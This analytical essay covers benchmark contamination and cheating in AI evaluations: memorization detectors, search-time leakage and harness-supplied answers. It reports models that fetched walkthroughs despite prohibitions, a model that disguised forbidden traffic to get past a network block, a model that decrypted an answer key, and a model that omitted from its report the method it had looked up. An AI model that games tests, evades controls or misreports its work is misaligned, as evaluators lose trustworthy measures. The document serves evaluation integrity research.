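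*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) compared models' results with and without exposure to the answers, using 2,048 small programming tasks that each had four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. One version of a model trained on the answers to half the tasks, and another version trained on the answers to the other half, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added only 3.2 to 10.7 points, even though the training data repeated each answer many times. The size of the gain depends on the experiment's design, and Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength. But the results confirm that a model can see an answer repeatedly and still often get it wrong.

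For a real benchmark, the question often has no clear answer, partly because it is hard to say which training data "without exposure to this item" would exclude. Deleting only the benchmark's copy of the username bug changes little, because later copies of Django still contain the repair, but deleting all of those copies too would remove much of what the model learned about the library. For `edit_only`, someone would also have to decide whether the release notes count as part of the item, and the result could depend on that decision.

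Chance makes individual passes even harder to judge. If exposure raises a model's chance of passing from 40% to 70%, then over many such items about three in every seven passes are due to exposure, but nobody can tell which ones. As Singh notes, even a word-for-word answer doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded without having seen the solution.

The counterfactual test does not detect shallow generalization. A model trained on near-copies of the other items might well have passed this one without ever seeing it, but the pass is still weaker evidence than it seems of how the model would do on problems outside the benchmark. The counterfactual is therefore better as a check on single memorized items than as a definition of an earned score.

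### Is recall an ability?

One could object to treating memory as contamination, because it is part of competence. An experienced programmer fixes many bugs by remembering similar ones, and employers pay for that experience. Much of the work people give to models has also been done before elsewhere, such as fixing a website that still runs an unpatched version of Django. To the owner of that site, a model that remembers the fix is a good model. Knowledge of a library also gradually becomes knowledge of its bugs, so any line between the two looks arbitrary.

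These points are true and would be a good reason to report recall as a separate score. But they don't justify using a bug-fixing score to predict success on bugs that nobody has fixed, which is how such scores are usually read. Schaeffer and colleagues' models reproduced solutions to competition problems but failed when the numbers changed. Those models were too small to have much ability beyond recall, and a leading model's performance would drop less. But memory may matter most on the items that are most informative about a leading model. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded SWE-bench Verified items with signs of exposure, success rates fell by more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix and by less than 10% on quicker ones.

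An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows how much memory can help a model on a long task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique that would match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

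Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account of the work, although it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, and Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when given the text of the paper.

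Even knowing the idea, Astra evidently had a lot of work left to do, which is a point in favour of counting recall as ability. Its run is some evidence of how well it can carry out a known method, but very poor evidence of whether it could find the method itself, which is what Epoch AI set out to measure. The username bug takes almost no work to fix once the idea is known, so a remembered repair is much weaker evidence of ability.

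### Accidental and deliberate exposure

Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in data for the final stages of training the Olmo 3 models. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark. This seems to have been an honest mistake, and the team has since fixed it. Outsiders could find the error only because the team publishes its training data.

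A developer could also do this on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million examples without the benchmarks scored 61.2%, but that took nearly ninety times as much data.

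Deliberate training on a benchmark is likely to inflate scores more efficiently than accidental exposure, since the developer can choose the number of copies and add them late, when little training remains to dilute them. But an inflated score doesn't show whether the training was deliberate. Half of ZebraLogic got into Olmo 3's training data by accident, and a careful cheat could use fewer copies than that or reword them.

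Carelessness lies between the two. A developer that knows its data come from public code can be expected to filter out well-known test items, and OpenAI urges developers to respect canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that benchmark authors insert so that filters can find their files. But filters mostly look for matching text, so they can miss reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the reworded near-copies they had found in Olmo 3's data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A developer can therefore run the standard checks in good faith and still be wrong about what its model was trained on.

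## Estimating how much of a score comes from memory

A memorized fix can look like ordinary work in a transcript, so evaluators have to infer recall from other evidence. Restricting access to answers during a test doesn't prevent recall. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro that stops models from fetching answers while they work, but acknowledges in its limitations section that models may still have memorized the fixes, which are public and older than the models.

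Ideally, an evaluator would find out how many points exposure added to the score. Most methods measure something easier, such as whether the training data contain a test item or whether the model can recite it. Converting these results into points requires further assumptions, which cause most of the disagreement.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, splits each item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage of text, then searches every training document for any run of eight tokens that also occurs in an item. Rare wording counts for more than common wording, and short items must match more closely than long ones. The paper removes the matches for the 18 benchmarks it reports and describes contamination as rare. Its figures leave out the Arabic text and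 some of the reasoning examples, where the removal was still under way.

Only someone with the training data can run this search, which for most leading models means the developer. The K2-Horizon developers also acknowledge that it misses paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched by meaning. For each test item, they took the 100 training examples that a similarity measure ranked closest and checked whether any posed the same problem. Every training dataset they examined contained duplicates of items from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They regard their counts as lower bounds.

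Finding a copy of a test in the training data doesn't show that the copy raised the score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on data that included ten copies of a test, and the models didn't solve more of it. Searching for copies is therefore more useful for cleaning data before training than for correcting a score afterwards.

### Completing a truncated problem

An evaluator who lacks the training data can show a model part of an item and see whether it supplies the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards, which shouldn't teach it anything. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

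One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B finished the question correctly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 continued with a different question. Wu and colleagues repeated this across whole benchmarks, including LiveMathBench, which was new at the time. With the first 60% of each problem, the models did as follows:

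| Benchmark and model | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The comparisons matter because a model can sometimes guess how a problem ends. Given the first 80% of each problem from AIME 2025, a recent competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for five of the 30 problems, and Llama did so for three. A model can also reach a right answer by accident, as Llama did on one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning. But guessing can't explain why Qwen2.5 completed the text of more than half the problems in MATH-500 and none in LiveMathBench.

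Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by prompting the model to recall answers it had already memorized. Because the benchmark was contaminated, researchers had drawn wrong conclusions about a training method as well as a model.

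A completion rate of 54.6% doesn't mean that memory added 54.6 points to Qwen2.5's score, because the model could have solved many of those problems anyway. OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified, which got models to reproduce repairs from memory, has the same limitation. A completion test may also miss a model that has memorized a repair but not the wording of the bug report.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related check on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure information online. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% when it had no tools and had to answer without thinking first. Some of the longer answers given without tools still contained deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short answers a better upper bound on memorization.

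### Reinforcement learning can hide the evidence

Another group of detectors uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most commercial models don't make these probabilities available to outsiders. It proposes giving a model the same item in several separate sessions, on the theory that reasoning will produce varied solutions and recall will not. That could work for a long repair, but on the username bug, attempts that don't rely on memory would also converge on the same two-line edit.

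Further training can weaken the signal, even with full access. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* trained a model with 7 billion parameters on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then tried ten detectors on both halves. The best detector ranked a random trained-on question above a random unseen one 89.1% of the time, and a simpler one based on loss did so 75.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

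The researchers then gave the model reinforcement learning on ordinary questions, using a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training strengthens the answers that do better than the group's average. Afterwards the best detector's score had fallen to 80.1% and the loss detector's to 61.3%. With more training, several detectors performed close to chance. The model still averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model with comparable training that never saw them, so it had not simply forgotten the questions.

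The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the model. On unseen questions, more of the correct answers are ones the model considered unlikely, and clipping reduces their influence. Training then reinforces the model's typical answers, and its confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on the questions it was trained on. With clipping switched off, the loss detector's score fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

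Reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model, so it could also hide accidental exposure without the developer intending it.

The researchers also trained finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The detector that had previously done best averaged only between 52% and 66% on the four models, because they had become more confident on the unseen questions as well. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger ones. But a clean result from this kind of detector is weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen a test.

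### Changing the question

If a model has memorized an answer, changing the question so that the answer is different should lower its score. Anthropic tried this on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. It had filtered the benchmark's images out of its training data, but found through a text search that most of the questions and answers remained. Anthropic then altered 100 items by hand. For example, a question about the second-highest series in a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

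Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to Mythos Preview's result, and reported a CharXiv score of 86.1% without tools.

When models from three developers all do better on the new questions, the new questions are probably slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memory. The sample is also small. With 100 items and a score of 86%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The test makes it unlikely that memorized answers account for much of the score, but they could still account for a few points. The test would also miss a model that remembered what a chart shows, rather than the answer to one question about it, because that memory would help on both versions.

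Anthropic left out its score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Many of the images had reached the training data through textbooks and homework-help sites. Few of the questions could easily be turned into new ones of similar difficulty. Those that could were mostly about charts and figures, and would not have represented the rest.

Anthropic thus had evidence of heavy exposure for both benchmarks, and published the score only where it could estimate the effect. That seems reasonable, since a score with known exposure can still be informative if one can check how much the exposure affected it.

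### Comparing public and private tasks

An evaluator that keeps some of its tasks private can compare a model's results on the two groups. METR did this for its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. It fits each model's results to the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

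In a March 2026 note, METR reported that 34 of its 228 tasks, about 15%, had public instructions and solutions. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% time horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, and sometimes raised them. But the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five long, public AI research tasks. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. This pattern would fit memorization, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR added that the RE-Bench tasks are about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. It suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

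METR's other calculations support that reading. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the added successes changed the slope of the fitted curve. With so few long tasks to constrain the curve, a shift of several hours is poor evidence of memorization.

The public tasks also differ in kind from the private ones, so a gap in scores can reflect what a model is good at. Choosing at random which tasks to publish would largely solve this problem, because any gap beyond chance would then be due to publication.

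In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin questions whether enough of METR's tasks are private. He looked at an earlier version of the task set with 170 tasks, of which 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks. METR had acknowledged that about 34% of all HCAST tasks had public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR had used. Eleven of those contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained public tasks whose solutions were private. From this, he estimated that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination.

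In a later note, METR counts only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public. The two figures cover different versions of the test, and Witkin's includes tasks without published solutions. But if solutions to some "private" tasks are available elsewhere online, comparing public and private tasks will underestimate the effect of memory. Witkin's further claim that contamination would have inflated the models' performance goes beyond the evidence, since a public solution may never have been memorized, and most models did about as well without METR's public tasks.

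### Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview

For programming tasks, an evaluator can compare the model's code with the reference solution, but it is hard to know how similar two independent solutions would normally be. To set a baseline, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured how similar 1,350 human solutions from 30 data science competitions were to one another. It flagged an agent's code only if, on two separate measures, the code was more similar to a human solution than 95% of pairs of human solutions were to each other. None of 924,750 comparisons met that standard.

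*SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly looked for a cluster of patches nearly identical to the reference solutions and found none, but it acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models hadn't memorized them. Neither check would detect a model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes the code differently.

Anthropic used a more elaborate version of this approach to test whether memorization explained Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Mythos Preview had beaten the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by a wide margin on all three, including 93.9% to 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

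Anthropic gave a Claude model each patch together with the reference solution and had it estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the patch was memorized. The model looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic told it to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. A simpler program also flagged patches that copied a lot of the reference solution's comments.

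Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older models used for comparison. If any model's attempt at an item was flagged, Anthropic removed that item for all models. No single threshold was obviously right, so Anthropic repeated the calculation across the full range. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

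In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution by itself, then seemed to "recall" the reference solution at the end. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference. If its first solution would have passed, memory changed the code but not the result, and removing the item is unfair to the model. If the first solution would have failed, memory was decisive. An auditor that only compares the final patch with the reference solution can't tell which of these happened.

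Anthropic also acknowledges some evidence that memorization affected the results. As it relaxed the filter to let suspicious items back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. This could be because Mythos Preview had memorized solutions to some hard items that the older models couldn't solve.

### How a false lead can survive the filter

*How good is Mythos?* summarizes an objection from K. Matthew Dupree, who argues that memorization can look like progress under Anthropic's method. If the auditor misses enough memorized solutions, a lead that comes entirely from memory can remain after filtering.

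Suppose that an old model solves 400 of 500 items and a new one solves the same 400 plus 60 more, all 60 from memory. The new model leads by 92% to 80%. The filter then removes 30 of the 60 memorized items and, by mistake or because both models had memorized them, 40 of the shared 400. That leaves 430 items:

new model: (460 − 70) / 430 = 90.7%

old model: (400 − 40) / 430 = 83.7%

In this invented example, the new model still leads by 7 points after filtering, although memory explains the whole gap. The lead shrinks by 5 points, which is more than Anthropic observed. A slightly weaker filter that removed 23 of the memorized items and 47 of the others would shrink the lead by only 3.4 points, very close to Anthropic's result.

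Anthropic describes removing items flagged for any model as conservative against Mythos Preview. This filter can lower Mythos Preview's score without reducing its lead over another model. When the filter removes an item that both models solved, the difference in items solved stays the same but the total gets smaller, so the lead in percentage points grows slightly.

Dupree's simulation, posted as kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*, helps show whether trying every threshold answers the objection. It gives the new model a false lead of about 10 points. Memorized items tend to get higher suspicion scores than the rest, but the two groups overlap. With those settings, Anthropic's rule would leave an average lead of about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7 and less than 1 point at the stricter threshold of 0.3. The false lead nearly disappears under a strict filter, whereas Mythos Preview's lead did not.

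A stable lead is evidence against memorization if the detector is as good as the one in Dupree's simulation, but not if it is worse. If the auditor's scores had nothing to do with memory, the filter would remove memorized and earned passes in equal proportions, and the lead would survive at every threshold. A stable lead could therefore mean that the model memorized little or that the auditor couldn't recognise memorization. To tell which, Anthropic could train a model on known solutions and measure how many memorized solutions its auditor catches. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but doesn't report a catch rate.

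*How good is Mythos?* gives another reason to doubt the auditor. The post estimates from Anthropic's chart that the median memorization probability was 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI had found less recall on Pro than on Verified. Either Mythos Preview had seen more of SWE-bench Pro than expected, or the auditor's estimates are unreliable. The post also reports that the chart implies an unfiltered score of 84.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although Anthropic's headline figure is 77.8%.

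The score on SWE-bench Verified is suspicious for a different reason. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of its 500 items. A model that passed only the other 418 would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed items. Some of those passes could come from good guesses about what the tests checked for, but memory helps most on items whose tests require a name that the task description doesn't give. Reporting the two models' scores on the 418 items alone would have been a useful check.

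### What private benchmarks can settle

Anthropic responds to doubts about its detectors mainly by saying that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. Its discussion of contamination gives no figures for these benchmarks, but other tests support this argument. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the Olympiad problems, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. AISI also tested both models on a private simulation of an attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 got no further than step 28.

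These results make it very unlikely that memory explains the whole lead on SWE-bench, since a model that is so much better at new problems should also be better at fixing bugs. They don't show how large the lead would have been without memory, because a model can become more capable and also memorize more answers.

*How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was about ten months ahead of the previous trend on SWE-bench Verified, three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, and less than one month ahead on a pooled set of cybersecurity tests. Memory could explain why the lead was largest on SWE-bench Verified, which is widely exposed. Another possible explanation is that scores on that benchmark had barely moved for almost a year, so any large improvement would have looked far ahead of the trend. Private programming tasks similar to those in SWE-bench would be more informative. If Mythos Preview's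 lead were much smaller on them, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much memory had added.

Two weeks after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and *SWE Atlas* reports that the company again screened the same three benchmarks for signs of memorization. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. But for memorization it refers readers to the Mythos Preview analysis, which can't show what a later model memorized. In April, Anthropic had said that SWE-bench Pro had "no public ground-truth leakage", but in June it changed "no" to "reduced".

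The June results include tests that memory is less likely to affect. Mythos 5 scored 55.0% on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, compared with 43.0% for Mythos Preview. To avoid contamination, Anthropic also used mathematics problems from papers published in March and April 2026. Both tests are evidence of real progress in mathematics, but neither measures how many SWE-bench repairs Mythos 5 remembered.

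## When the answer is found or supplied during the test

A model that gets a solution from the web, leftover files or its harness usually leaves a record, such as a download or an opened file, so evaluators can count these cases. They can also rerun the test with that source blocked, which they can't do for a solution the model has memorized.

### Answers on the open web

Cybench takes its hacking challenges from past competitions, and contestants often post walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found four runs in which a model had passed by finding a flag or walkthrough online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman put this at 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench transcripts, which they call a lower bound because the search may have missed some cases.

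Question-and-answer benchmarks leak more simply, because people upload whole copies of them with the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three such benchmarks. The agents found copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 written by experts), about 1% in SimpleQA, and 2 to 4% in GPQA. In one transcript, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the copy and submitted the copied one.

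Blocking Hugging Face cut accuracy by about 15%, but only on the questions for which an agent had found a copy. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam is small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

The later conference abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports the drop but not its size. The full effect of searching could be larger, because the check detected only copies on Hugging Face. It could also be smaller for other products, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

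In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of leak. In the mildest, the search results list pages that belong to a benchmark. In the next, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source, but no answer. In the worst, the page also contains the answer. They mainly tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which draws on medical exams, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right about 97.5% of the time when it opened a page with the answer, compared with 84.4% when it had only seen benchmark pages in its search results.

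Their headline figure, that search leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, is weaker. It matches the result on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no leak of any grade. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, so found answers can account for at most 2 points. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives −2.9 points, from 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions without leaks. Agents probably search longer on hard questions and so run into more leaks. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking the source and asking the same questions again.

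### Later code, project history and leftover files

CAISI found o3 looking up answers on SWE-bench Verified in only two runs, or 0.1% of its transcripts, though this is again a lower bound. The answer may also already be on the test machine if the evaluator has copied a project history that includes changes made after the bug report. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read some of these later changes, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on.

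Those models date from 2025, and audits of newer ones give much higher figures. Jain's audit for Cursor covered 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the runs the model found the fix on the web, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of models on SWE-bench Pro. Each comparison used only items that every model being compared had passed. An item counted as a violation if any passing attempt showed deliberate exploitation that bore on the grade. The violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

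Most of the recent fall came from models no longer taking fixes from project histories. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models are better behaved, because their runs came from different test setups and they had not equalized access to the history or the internet. Some models may have stopped copying fixes only because the evaluator had removed the history.

Evaluators also accidentally leave answers where agents can find them. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative software projects, gave agents a private access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The token also gave access to the repository that held the benchmark's questions and reference answers, and in a few runs agents retrieved them.

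Blocking one way to find the answer can leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe an item whose history had been sealed, so repeating the recorded command no longer retrieved anything. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* uses a broader block, cutting every network connection except the one to the model. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, but the block still stopped it.

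### How many points a found answer adds

Like a remembered answer, a found one raises the score only in runs that would otherwise have failed:

points added = points from runs that used a found answer × share of those runs that would otherwise have failed

Jain's figures give a rough value for the last term. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, and 63% of its passes used a retrieved fix, so those passes accounted for about 55 points of the score. When Jain removed the history and restricted the internet, the score fell 14 points to 73.0%. So only about a quarter of the passes that used a retrieved fix seem to have depended on it.

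Other tests have had similar results. While preparing *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, its developers found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 items that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, about two-thirds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the questions, the model still answered eight correctly.

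The effect varies widely between models. Under Jain's restrictions, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Cutting internet access also removes documentation that a programmer could fairly use, so the drop in scores overstates the effect of losing access to answers. But Jain's restricted setup still let models install packages, which o3 had done to get newer code, so some answers may have remained available. A model may also have memorized a fix that it can no longer download.

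### Telling models not to look

Evaluators can also leave the internet connected and ask models not to use it for answers. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats*, using 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. They gave 22 models a web search tool and ran each model on each challenge under three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating. Another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The strictest listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

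| Prompt | Passes | Passes with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 | 37.1% |
| Rule | 204 | 30 | 14.7% |
| Rule with threat of failure | 185 | 11 | 5.9% |

The middle row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the challenges.

With no rule, 78 of 506 runs (15%) were passes with cheating, about fifty times CAISI's figure. The models were newer, but the definition of cheating was also broader. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for the named challenge or competition, even if the model found no walkthrough. They also counted attempts to read flags or evaluation files on the test machine. The cheating in a "cheated pass" may therefore not have helped the model pass.

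This matters for their claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. They divide a model's passes by its clean passes, which assumes it would have failed every challenge on which it cheated. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them cleanly, so its score counts as inflated 2.4 times. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, and the researchers warn that differences of up to four challenges could be chance. The rise from eight to 20 is well beyond that, so the eight clean passes were a poor estimate of what the model could do.

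The prompts worked much better against web searches than against other cheating. The number of runs with forbidden searches fell from 161 under the mildest prompt to 25 under the most severe, while the number in which models probed the test machine rose from 15 to 20. In eight runs under the two stricter prompts, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

### Answers supplied by the harness

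A model can also receive an answer without looking for it. In April 2026, an audit by the DebugML group reported that harnesses, the software around the models, had passed answers to models in leading submissions to Terminal-Bench 2 and to USACO, a set of programming-contest problems. This affected more than 1,000 transcripts in total. DebugML distinguishes harness-level cheating, in which the harness supplies the answer or otherwise rigs the test, from task-level cheating, in which the model itself takes a shortcut during the run.

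Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, hosts a collection of 1,000 Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts with labels based on this distinction, most of them contributed by DebugML. The collection has 469 examples of harness-level cheating and 373 of task-level cheating. It exists to test automatic judges, so these proportions don't show how common either kind of cheating is.

It matters whether the model found the answers or the developer supplied them, because a developer can put solutions to every item into the harness and contaminate the whole submission. A model that searches for answers will find some and miss others, and its successes on the remaining items are still evidence of its ability. When the developer supplies the solutions, the model may only have been following its instructions, in which case the evaluator can't infer from its conduct how it behaves when left to itself.

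Terminal-Bench makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It calls a model's own shortcuts "reward hacking" and uses "cheating" only for what submitters do to help their agents. It now requires transcripts for every passing run, partly so that an automatic judge can check them.

One case is hard to classify as either harness-level or task-level cheating. An agent called ForgeCode starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, according to Terminal-Bench, it downloaded the solution and put it in the notes. The answer was therefore part of the model's instructions when it began the task proper, as in harness-level cheating. But the agent, not the developer, had put it there during the run, as in task-level cheating. Terminal-Bench lists this among its instances of cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, scoring the affected runs as zero and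 leaving the submission up.

With the *SlackBench* token, the evaluators accidentally supplied the access and the agents chose to use it. The label "harness-level" would mislead if it implied that a competitor had tried to gain an advantage, and "task-level" would leave out the evaluators' mistake.

### A remembered walkthrough and a fetched one

Suppose two models attempt the same Cybench challenge. One saw a walkthrough in training and carries out the attack from memory. The other downloads the same walkthrough during the test and follows it. Both get the flag, but neither found the target's weakness itself, so the two passes are about equally poor evidence that a model can break into a system nobody has described.

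The runs do differ in other ways. The transcript shows the second model's download, but it may contain no sign that the first model remembered the walkthrough. The second model could have skipped the download, whereas the first may not have recognised that it was remembering the walkthrough. Responsibility also differs, because an evaluator can disconnect the internet, but only the developer could have kept the walkthrough out of the training data. The rules partly determine whether these differences justify calling one model a cheat and the other a success.

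**Where the rules allow search**, finding the answer can be the skill being tested. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds information, so answering from memory is the shortcut. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts without any tools. When the researchers gave it a searchable library with the supporting documents removed, it answered only 8.0%. They also wrote 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model they tested answered fewer than 2% of these. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp.

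But not every answer found through permitted searching is a good one. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from BrowseComp, located the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. The model was allowed to search, and it showed considerable skill, but it didn't find the information by following evidence, as it would have to for a real question with no answer key. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in its single-agent results and marked them wrong.

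It helps to distinguish information that would exist in real use, such as a page of evidence for a BrowseComp question, from information that exists only because the item is old or part of a test, such as the answer key. A Cybench walkthrough is also the second kind if the score is meant to predict attacks on new targets. If the rules allow search, the model that fetches the walkthrough has broken no rule, and its pass is no worse as evidence than the other model's, so it would be a mistake to label only the fetched pass as cheating.

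When the rules don't address looking up solutions, current practice treats a model that fetches a solution differently from one that remembers it. In the Cybench study's first condition, a pass counted as cheated if the model used its search tool to fetch a walkthrough, but as clean if the model remembered the same walkthrough. Discounting the first pass is reasonable, but the second should be discounted too, and it isn't only because auditors can't see that the model remembered the walkthrough.

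One could reply that a capable model should realise that a hacking challenge isn't a test of looking things up. Luo and colleagues' standard for a violation gives this reply some support, because it requires a concrete mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade, and a download can show all three. In one of their examples, an agent that was supposed to write tests asked for the "verbatim" text of the project's own test file. Recalling an answer from training will rarely provide such clear evidence of intent.

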